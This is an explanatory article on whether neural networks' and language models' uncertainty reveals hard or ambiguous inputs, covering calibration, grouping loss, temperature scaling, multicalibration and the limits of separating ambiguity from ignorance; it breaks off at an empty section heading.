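# Does a Neural Network's Uncertainty Show Which Inputs Are Hard or Ambiguous?

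## What uncertainty, calibration, difficulty and ambiguity mean

A neural network that classifies images or texts returns a number for every label it can choose. The numbers lie between zero and one and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. An image might get 0.90 for "fox", 0.07 for "dog", and the rest spread over other animals. A large language model returns the same kind of list for the next token (a word or part of one) and builds its answer by choosing one token after another. Confidence is the probability a model gives to its chosen answer, whether someone reads it from the outputs or asks the model to state it in words. A model is uncertain when that probability is low or when other answers have probabilities close to it.

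Researchers often treat a model's uncertainty as information about the input. If the model is unsure, they conclude that the input is hard, ambiguous, close to the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which a classifier's prediction changes), or in need of longer reasoning. For example, *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) uses model confidence as its proxy for reasoning difficulty, on the grounds that an unsure model spreads its answers widely, "thus implying a more challenging reasoning process".

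### Uses of the assumption

The practice goes back at least to Lewis and Gale (1994), who trained a classifier to sort newswire titles into categories in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. The most common category covered only about one title in 200, so titles picked at random for labelling would have been nearly all negatives. Lewis and Gale started with three positive examples and used the classifier to score every unlabelled title. In each of 249 rounds, they added labels for the four titles with estimated probabilities closest to 0.5 (two above and two below) and retrained the classifier. This method, called uncertainty sampling, cut the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 500.

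Lewis and Gale justified uncertainty sampling with a modest claim about one classifier's errors. When examples have no labels, we have to use the classifier itself to estimate which ones it gets wrong. Later accounts made broader claims. *A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (2024) describes uncertainty-based methods as selecting the "most ambiguous" samples. *Querying Easily Flip-flopped Samples for Deep Active Learning* (2024) starts from the intuition that the samples closest to the decision boundary are the most uncertain, but adds that this distance usually can't be computed for deep networks with many classes.

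A second use is to save money by having a cheap model try every question first and sending the ones it is unsure about to a stronger, more expensive model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes one such router for multiple-choice questions. If only one option looks plausible, the standard model answers, and if several do, the question goes to a model that reasons at length. The same survey reports that small models matched a large one on the 20% of queries where they were most confident. Other systems use a single model and vary how much it reasons. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) examines using confidence to decide when the model should reason step by step.

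Sometimes the stronger solver is a person. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) say in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that a main reason to estimate uncertainty is to pass uncertain predictions to human experts. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) includes a human expert as the last tier, after two models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that in autonomous software agents, confidence is the signal for whether to act, ask the user or stop.

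Interpretability research, which studies the computation inside networks, uses uncertainty to choose what to examine. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which sentences in a chain of reasoning change the final answer. They ran a reasoning model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and kept ten "challenging" ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This makes technical sense, since no sentence can visibly shift an answer that never varies. But the problem they work through in most detail is unambiguous, even though the model's answers to it vary. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because five digits at four bits each make 20, and the leading 6 starts with a zero that is dropped.

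*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) treats individual tokens with high entropy as "forks" where reasoning can branch. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) looks for the input features that would have to change for the model to become less uncertain. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tests whether language models use more of their layers to process uncertain outputs.

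Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, describe how language researchers came to treat difficulty, disagreement among human labellers and model uncertainty as interchangeable. Some treated the entropy of a model's labels as disagreement among people, and others proposed replacing human labellers with classifiers. Many knew this was a simplification and used it as a starting point. Mickus and colleagues also acknowledge that the three have overlapping causes, which is why the simplification often looks harmless.

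### Ways to read uncertainty off a model

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the highest probability in the output. The next simplest is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Predictive entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, uses all the probabilities. It is measured in bits, and is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when every answer has an equal share. These measures can rank two outputs differently, even with only three labels.

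| Measure | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits |

Both outputs have the same highest probability. The left-hand output is more uncertain when measured by the gap between the top two probabilities, because the model gives two labels equal probability. The right-hand output is more uncertain when measured by entropy, because the model spreads probability over three labels. The three measures disagree on how to rank inputs only when there are three or more labels, so a researcher who collects "the most uncertain images" from a thousand-class problem gets a different collection with each measure.

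Uncertainty is harder to measure for free text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers get low probabilities even when they are good. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.9 in this example. Entropy over tokens has a different problem. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that it can be high where the candidate tokens are nearly equivalent, such as "company" and "company's", and the choice doesn't affect the reasoning. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping paraphrases together, and computing the entropy over the groups.

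Consistency can also be measured by rewording the prompt instead of sampling again from the same one. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice competition problem about a complex number, which it correctly answered with E. They then gave it seven reworded versions with the same mathematical content. It answered E twice and A three times, and twice gave no usable answer. Four of the 21 pairs of responses agree (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), so the consistency is 0.19.

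Disagreement can also be measured across a set of different models. Mickus and colleagues measure the share of models that choose a label other than the most common one, and separately measure the average entropy of the models' own outputs. Disagreement can be high even when average entropy is low. For example, if five models are each certain of a different label, they disagree completely, but each model's output has zero entropy.

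Finally, we can ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence is often the only signal a user sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that it can be accurate when the token probabilities are not, and vice versa. Token probabilities also change with the text around the answer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) keeps the answers fixed and compares token probabilities with stated confidence in three prompt contexts.

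### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two separate ways a confidence score can be good. It means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, commonly ten. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three groups.

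| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.07. The model is overconfident in the top group and underconfident in the bottom one, and ECE counts both as error. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, would show the direction of each error. The ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the borders between groups, a choice that papers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain.

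Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets won by someone who draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half a win. In the table, 73 right and 27 wrong answers make 1,971 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 848 of them and ties in 685, so AUROC is (848 + 342.5) / 1,971, or about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

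A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and the reverse is also possible. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.73, its overall accuracy, ECE would fall to zero and AUROC to 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out this case, in which the scores are perfectly calibrated but give no information about which answers to doubt. Subtracting 0.3 from each of the original scores would preserve their ranking and leave AUROC at 0.60, but raise ECE to 0.27.

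Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on the job. Ranking is enough to pick the hundred most doubtful inputs for labelling, but deciding whether the risk of a wrong answer justifies an expert's time requires confidence values that match how often the model is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures ranking, because models often state their confidence on a distorted scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. A test of the raw numbers would therefore penalise signals that still rank answers usefully. Both measures compare confidence with the model's own correctness over many answers, so neither shows what a confidence of 0.9 guarantees about any single input or how other solvers would fare.

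### Model error, difficulty and ambiguity

Difficulty is how often a stated population of people or models gets an input wrong. Bao and colleagues use the share of a reference group of eight language models that fail a problem, and drop the model under study from the group when they test its confidence signals, so that its own mistakes cannot create the correlation they are looking for. The population has to be part of the definition because populations differ. On two collections of competition mathematics, the failure rates of the eight models matched difficulty ratings derived from human performance with rank correlations of only 0.354 and 0.535. (Rank correlation, Spearman's coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two scales put the same items in the same order.)

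Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that "Difficulty is subjective". They add that it depends on the rules of the test, since a model that fails a problem in one attempt may solve it if allowed five. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) concludes instead that a probe can capture the absolute difficulty of problems. The probe is a small predictor trained to forecast the entropy of a model's answers from the network's internal activations. Its forecast rises with the labelled levels of a mathematics benchmark and is higher again on harder competitions. This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because people set those levels, and the rise shows only that the forecasts match their labels on average, over problems that run from easy to very hard. The same rise could appear even if the forecasts and labels disagreed on many individual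 problems.

An input is ambiguous if it has more than one valid answer or reading. This depends only on what counts as correct, not on who is trying to answer. Human disagreement is the spread of labels that different people give the same input. It is evidence of ambiguity but doesn't prove it, since people also disagree because of differences in expertise, bias and cultural background, as Mickus and colleagues note.

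An input can be difficult, ambiguous or answered wrongly by a particular model, in any combination. The complex-number problem in the table, which had a difficulty of 0.75 for the reference models, is the one that Qwen3-8B solved in its original wording.

| Input | Hard? | Valid answers | A model is right | A model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 7 × 8?" | No, for adults | One | "56" | "54" |
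| "Name a city in France." | No, for adults | Many | "Lyon" | "Geneva" |
| Complex-number problem | Yes, for language models | One | Qwen3-8B, original wording | Qwen3-8B, premises in another order |
| "Find positive whole numbers with x² − 61y² = 1." | Yes, for adults | Infinitely many | x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980 | x = 8, y = 1 (which gives 3) |

A model may be unsure in any of these rows. Asked ten times for a city in France, it may name six different ones. Semantic entropy is high because Lyon and Marseille are different answers, even though the question is trivial and there is almost no chance of error. The number 66666 produces a similar spread of answers for an unrelated reason. The entropy alone does not show which kind of question produced it.

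Scoring can also make ambiguity look like model error or difficulty. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two readings, and if a dataset records only one of them, a model that chooses the other is scored as wrong. If many models choose the unrecorded reading, the sentence also appears difficult.

Different uses of uncertainty require different information. Routing a question from a cheap model to an expensive one helps only if the cheap model would get it wrong and the expensive one would get it right. If both would get it wrong, routing only adds cost. Asking the user to clarify helps with the telescope example but not with the complex number. Calling in an expert is worthwhile when experts find the input easy.

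### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the true distribution of answers and remains even for a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or training could reduce it. Gawlikowski and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a measurement that loses information. A city and a forest can have the same temperature, and then no classifier could use temperature alone to tell them apart. Their example of unknown data is a picture of a bird given to a network trained on cats and dogs.

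Aleatoric uncertainty corresponds fairly closely to ambiguity, more closely than epistemic uncertainty does to difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list questions with several valid answers among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty. But noise is also a source. A blurred photograph of one animal, for example, has a single correct label, but the pixels don't contain enough information to determine it.

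Epistemic uncertainty does not correspond to difficulty, because it depends on one model's training history, while difficulty is relative to a population. Every resident of a village may know the baker's name, but a network whose training data never included it has high epistemic uncertainty about a question the villagers find easy. Conversely, a model trained on thousands of variants of a competition problem may have very little epistemic uncertainty about a problem that most people fail.

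Aleatoric uncertainty is also a poor measure of difficulty. It can cause failures, since nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average. But most of the reference models fail the complex-number problem, which has no aleatoric uncertainty. They all answer the French city question correctly, despite its high aleatoric uncertainty, as long as the marker accepts every valid answer.

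The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a model abstain when its uncertainty is aleatoric, and look something up or train further when it is epistemic. This requires a way to tell the two apart from the model's behaviour, and a single list of probabilities does not show where the uncertainty comes from. *U-Space* (2026) looks for the sources inside a language model and separates four categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity and incompleteness. When the experimenters pushed the model's activations along the ambiguity direction during reasoning, the model lost confidence in the targeted passage, even though the question had not become more ambiguous.

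As a shortcut, Kim and colleagues count a model as epistemically uncertain whenever it picks the wrong option from a list that contains the right one. This requires only an answer key, but it treats every confident error as uncertainty and every lucky guess as certainty.

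## Theory: what calibration guarantees about a single input

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the correct label and P̂ the confidence. This condition constrains the average accuracy over all inputs that get confidence p, but not the chance of a correct answer on any single input.

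Suppose a language model samples its answers, so it can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. It answers half the questions in a test correctly with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.55, so its overall accuracy is 0.75. If it reports a confidence of 0.75 on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, like the earlier model that always reported 0.73, but its confidence doesn't show which half a question belongs to.

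Language models that state their confidence in words can come close to this. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how stated confidence clusters near a few high values, so that many different internal states produce the same stated value and differences between inputs no longer show.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) collects passages from textbooks and papers that treat a calibrated score as the true probability for the individual case. Its counterexample is a classifier that gives everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer. The score is calibrated if 60% of the group have cancer, even if everyone in one half has it and only 20% of the other half do. In that case, 60% is the wrong risk for every person in the group. High accuracy doesn't rule out such errors, since a classifier can choose the best label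 for every input and still report the wrong probability.

### Splitting the squared error

The Brier score measures what the constant confidence misses. It takes the difference between the confidence S and the outcome Y (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it and averages over all answers. Let Q be the true chance of being right on an input, and C the average of Q over all inputs with the same confidence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the split as

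E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is calibration loss, the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. The second is grouping loss, the variation in the true chance of being right, Q, among inputs with equal confidence. The third is irreducible, because even someone who knew Q exactly could not predict the outcome of a single attempt.

The constant 0.75 has zero calibration loss. The true chances lie 0.2 above and 0.2 below the average, so grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible part is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.1475. The sum is 0 + 0.04 + 0.1475 = 0.1875. Calculating the average squared error directly gives the same total. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the constant is off by 0.25 on the three quarters of answers that are right and by 0.75 on the quarter that are wrong, and 0.75 ×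 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875.

Here are four ways the same model could report its confidence in the same answers.

| Confidence on the 0.95 half and the 0.55 half | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1475 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.1475 | 0.77 |
| 0.85 and 0.45 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.1575 | 0.77 |
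| 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.3075 | 0.23 |

The third row is underconfident by 0.1 everywhere, but it has a better Brier score than the calibrated constant because it separates the two halves. Like the third row, the last row has no grouping loss, but it ranks the halves in the wrong order. Grouping loss arises only when inputs with different chances of a correct prediction share a confidence value. Having no grouping loss guarantees that higher confidence means a better chance only if the model is also calibrated.

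How much of the error counts as irreducible depends on how finely we describe the inputs. If each picture has one correct label and an image classifier always returns the same label for the same picture, it is either right or wrong on that picture, so Q is 0 or 1. If such a classifier had an accuracy of 75% and always reported 0.75, its irreducible error would be zero and all of its 0.1875 error would be grouping loss. If we describe a picture only as "a blurred photograph of a dog", Q becomes the classifier's accuracy on such photographs, and part of the error counts as irreducible again. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado likewise define calibration and irreducible error relative to a level of information.

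### Measurements of grouping loss

Grouping loss is hard to measure because a test set usually has only one outcome per input, which isn't enough to determine Q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They sort a network's predictions into 15 bins by confidence. Within each bin, a decision tree splits the inputs into regions according to the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They then compute the accuracy in each region on inputs not used to build the tree. If the network is right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, at the same confidence of 0.7, its true chance of being right must vary. The estimate includes corrections for chance differences between small regions and for the unequal confidences inside a bin. It is a lower bound because it doesn't capture variation within a region.

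They applied this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The test sets included ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the categories in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. They also tested BART, a language model trained to match questions to topics, on topics it had seen in training and on new ones. The last column gives grouping loss after recalibration by isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed near that level, without reversing the order of any two confidences.

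| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | Grouping loss after recalibration (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

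Recalibration reduced the calibration loss of both image classifiers to 0.000 but barely changed their grouping loss. ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet-R is therefore a real network with roughly the same problem as the constant 0.75. It is calibrated on average, but overconfident on some kinds of picture and underconfident on others. On familiar data the method found little or no grouping loss, which is good news for ordinary use, but the method gives only a lower bound, so a result near zero can't prove that none exists.

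Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and derived its confidence from the consistency of several sampled answers. Confidence was close to accuracy overall and acceptably close for Americans and French people, but far from it for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Even so, the estimated grouping loss was tiny. Either the decision tree missed the split by nationality or the affected groups were too small to change the average much. A low grouping loss therefore doesn't guarantee that confidence matches accuracy within any particular group.

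The same model did much worse when it stated its confidence in answers about who composed a piece of music. Ordinary recalibration cut its calibration loss from 94.66 to 0.04 (values are multiplied by 100), but cut grouping loss only from 9.55 to 9.13. Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups and recalibrated each group separately, which reduced grouping loss to 0.89. The gain came from information about the questions that the confidence score did not contain. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions.

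### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Temperature scaling adds one number to this calculation:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze it.
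2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and record the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Search for the T that minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct label) on these examples.
4. Use the same T for every new input.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence by pulling the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence. Dividing all the logits by the same temperature doesn't change which one is largest, so the predictions stay the same. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

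With two classes, confidence at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits. A larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. Gaps of 2 and 4 give confidences of 0.88 and 0.98 when T is 1, and 0.73 and 0.88 when T is 2. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change the order of the inputs, so AUROC and the list of the hundred inputs with the lowest confidence also stay the same. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that the same holds, apart from ties, for every recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores.

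Remapping the confidence score doesn't reduce grouping loss either, because inputs that shared a score before the remapping still share one afterwards. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that grouping loss stays the same if the original score can be recovered from the new one, and rises if the remapping merges scores that had different accuracies. With two classes, temperature scaling can therefore calibrate confidence without making it a better guide to which inputs are hard for the model.

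With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because the new confidence depends on all the logits, not just the old confidence. The invented example below uses T = 2, which is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one.

| Input | Probabilities before | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
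| A | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

B starts with the higher confidence and ends with the lower one, because a high temperature lowers the top class's probability more when the remaining probability is spread over several classes than when it is concentrated in one. Temperature scaling doesn't guarantee that the new order is better. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that earlier work disagrees about whether it helps a model decide when to abstain. In their experiments, it improved calibration but not the ranking of inputs by confidence. The methods that did improve the ranking used more information, such as the network's internal features or the outputs of several models.

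Having many classes also makes the fitting harder. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) notes that the usual objective raises the probability of the correct label, and so lowers confidence in a wrong prediction only indirectly. It proposes fitting the temperature to a single yes-or-no question, whether the prediction is correct. More flexible methods can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which learns a weight for every pair of classes, raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 25.49% because it overfitted the small calibration set.

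With many classes, "calibrated" is a weaker claim because it usually refers only to the top label, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain, and places no condition on the smaller probabilities. If a classifier with top-label calibration gives 0.6 to "wolf" and 0.35 to "husky", "wolf" is right in 60% of such cases, but the 0.35 may not match how often "husky" is right.

### Calibration within subgroups

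One way to strengthen the guarantee is to require calibration within each of several groups, such as each language. Overall calibration doesn't ensure this. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight families of language models in over 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and the other languages. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the requirement to a large collection of groups that may overlap. A medical question in Hindi then belongs to both the medical group and the Hindi group, and confidence has to match accuracy in each.

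Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a simple algorithm for this. It finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes the most squared error, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. In the example with the constant 0.75, suppose the collection contains the set of all questions and the half with a 0.95 chance. The algorithm first raises the confidence on that half to 0.95, which lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1675. It then lowers the confidence on the questions still at 0.75 to their observed accuracy of 0.55, which brings the score to its minimum of 0.1475. Together, the two corrections remove all 0.04 of the grouping loss.

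This works only because someone included the right group in the collection. If the groups were instead school subjects, each with the same mix of 0.95 and 0.55 questions, a constant prediction of 0.75 would already be multicalibrated, so the algorithm would change nothing.

Fedorova and colleagues found a similar case in the answers of Qwen3-8B after calibrating its confidence by topic. On computer-security questions with confidence between 70% and 80%, the model looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. They then split these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning. Accuracy was 50.0% when it had and 90.6% when it had not, although confidence was almost the same. Calibrating by such properties of the reasoning as well as by topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question-answering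 benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic alone.

If every input were its own group, a multicalibrated confidence would equal the true chance of being right on each input. But calibrating a group requires graded answers from that group, and a new question has none. Practical definitions also allow more error in small groups, so the guarantee is weakest for rare kinds of input. In the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use, the permitted squared error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the inputs, so a group that makes up 1% of the inputs may have a hundred times the squared error allowed over the whole set.

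### When confidence does track the chance of error

If calibration loss and grouping loss are both zero, then S = C = Q, and the confidence on each input is the model's true chance of being right on it. Real scores only approximate this, but when both losses are small, confidence is still close to the true chance on most inputs. The two losses add up to E[(S − Q)²], the average squared distance between confidence and the true chance. If they total 0.0025, the root-mean-square distance is 0.05, and at most one input in 16 can be off by 0.2 or more, since 0.0025 / 0.2² = 1/16. In this sense, low confidence identifies the inputs on which this model is likely to fail, if the score is calibrated and discriminates as well as possible.

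It is hard to know whether a score discriminates as well as possible. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier's loss into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. With squared error, refinement error is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss. If two confidence scores refer to the same answers, the irreducible loss is the same for both, so the score with the lower refinement error has less grouping loss. But this comparison doesn't show how much grouping loss the better score still has. A Brier score of 0.15 could come from perfect confidence scores on unpredictable inputs or from poor ones on predictable inputs. AUROC has the same limitation. The perfect confidence scores in the example reach an AUROC of only 0.77, because the model's answers to half the questions are about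 as likely to be right as wrong.

Berta and colleagues also found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different points in training. They recommend stopping training when refinement error is lowest and then correcting calibration by rescaling, which is easy but can't reduce refinement error.

The chance of error in this result is specific to one model, to inputs like those in the calibration data, and to the labels used to mark the model's answers. The choice of labels matters when people disagree, and a majority label hides that disagreement. Suppose a dataset records only one of the two readings of "I saw the man with the telescope". A model that picks each reading half the time has a 50% chance of matching the label, so a confidence of 0.5 is correct. A confidence of 0.5 is also correct when a question has one valid answer but the model never learned it and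 guesses between two options.

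## Theory: whether a model's output can separate ambiguity from ignorance

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, work out when a language model's outputs can show whether it is unsure because a question has several valid answers or because it hasn't learned the right one. For example, "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, while "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas. A model that spreads its probability over several answers to each question still has something to learn about the first, but may have learned the truth exactly about the second.

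They compare two distributions over answers, with paraphrases counted as one answer. The model's distribution is p, and the true distribution is p*. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy −Σ p*ᵢ log pᵢ, which is the model's average loss on answers that follow the true distribution. It splits into two parts:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part. KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*ᵢ log(p*ᵢ/pᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Logarithms in this section are natural, so values are in nats, and log 2 is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

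### Questions with one right answer

If a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and epistemic uncertainty is the negative log of the probability the model gives to that answer. It is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1.

High entropy then forces high epistemic uncertainty, because an output with high entropy can't give a large probability to any answer, including the right one. For example, suppose there are ten possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.79 nats, the entropy of an even spread over six answers. The largest probability is then at most 0.5, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats. The model's most probable answer can still be right. If the model gives 0.4 to the right answer and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the entropy is 2.0 nats.

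Low entropy can't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a model with low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose the average loss is 0.3, 80% of outputs have low entropy, and each of those gives its top answer at least 0.95. (An entropy below 0.2 nats is enough to ensure this.) If the top answer in a low-entropy output is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05, and the loss is at least −log 0.05, or 3.0. Such errors can therefore make up at most 0.3/3.0, or 10%, of all outputs, and 10% of all outputs is 12.5% of the low-entropy ones. So the probability that a low-entropy output has an epistemic uncertainty of at most −log 0.95 = 0.05 is at least 0.87. In general, the bound is

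1 − (average loss) / (−log(1 − minimum top confidence) × share of low-entropy outputs).

The guarantee weakens when confident outputs are rare. If only 30% of outputs had low entropy, the bound would drop to 0.67. Even at 0.87, up to one in eight confident answers may be wrong, and the bound doesn't identify which ones.

Together, the two results explain why entropy works so well on ordinary quiz questions. Both depend on there being a single right answer.

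### Questions with several valid answers

Suppose a model gives 50/50 to two answers. The table shows how its uncertainty splits under three possible truths.

| True distribution | Aleatoric part, H(p*) | Epistemic part, KL(p* ‖ p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Only one answer is right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model's output and the total are the same in every row, and only the truth differs. The model has nothing left to learn in the top row, while all of its uncertainty in the bottom row is ignorance.

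Tomov and colleagues prove that every output has this problem:

1. Take any output p over K possible answers.
2. Suppose the true distribution is equal to p. Then the divergence is zero.
3. Suppose instead that the only right answer is the one with the smallest probability in p. Then the divergence is −log of that smallest probability.
4. The K probabilities add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/K, and the divergence is at least log K.
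5. The output p is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from p alone is also the same.

This rules out entropy, semantic entropy, top confidence, the gap between the top two answers, and any other formula that uses only these probabilities. Sampling more answers from the model doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of p. Calibration doesn't help either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows that the average predictive entropy of a fully calibrated model is the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so an average of 1 nat could be entirely aleatoric or entirely epistemic.

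Confident outputs also stop being a reliable sign that the model knows the answer. If the truth is 50/50 and the model gives 95/5, entropy is only 0.2 nats but the divergence is 0.83. If a question were known to have two equally likely answers, low entropy would be the warning sign. Tomov and colleagues point out that the obstacle is not knowing how ambiguous a question is, since anyone who knew the true distribution could calculate the divergence directly, but in practice that distribution is unknown.

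Epistemic uncertainty in this sense measures how far a model's distribution of answers is from the true one, not how often the model is wrong. A model that always names Lyon when asked for a city in France is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is high because the true distribution also includes Marseille and Paris. A model that predicts 50/50 for a fair coin has zero epistemic uncertainty, even though it is wrong half the time. The impossibility result is about whether the model has learned the distribution of answers, which matters for a doctor comparing treatments but less for a user who wants one acceptable answer.

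### Disagreement within an ensemble

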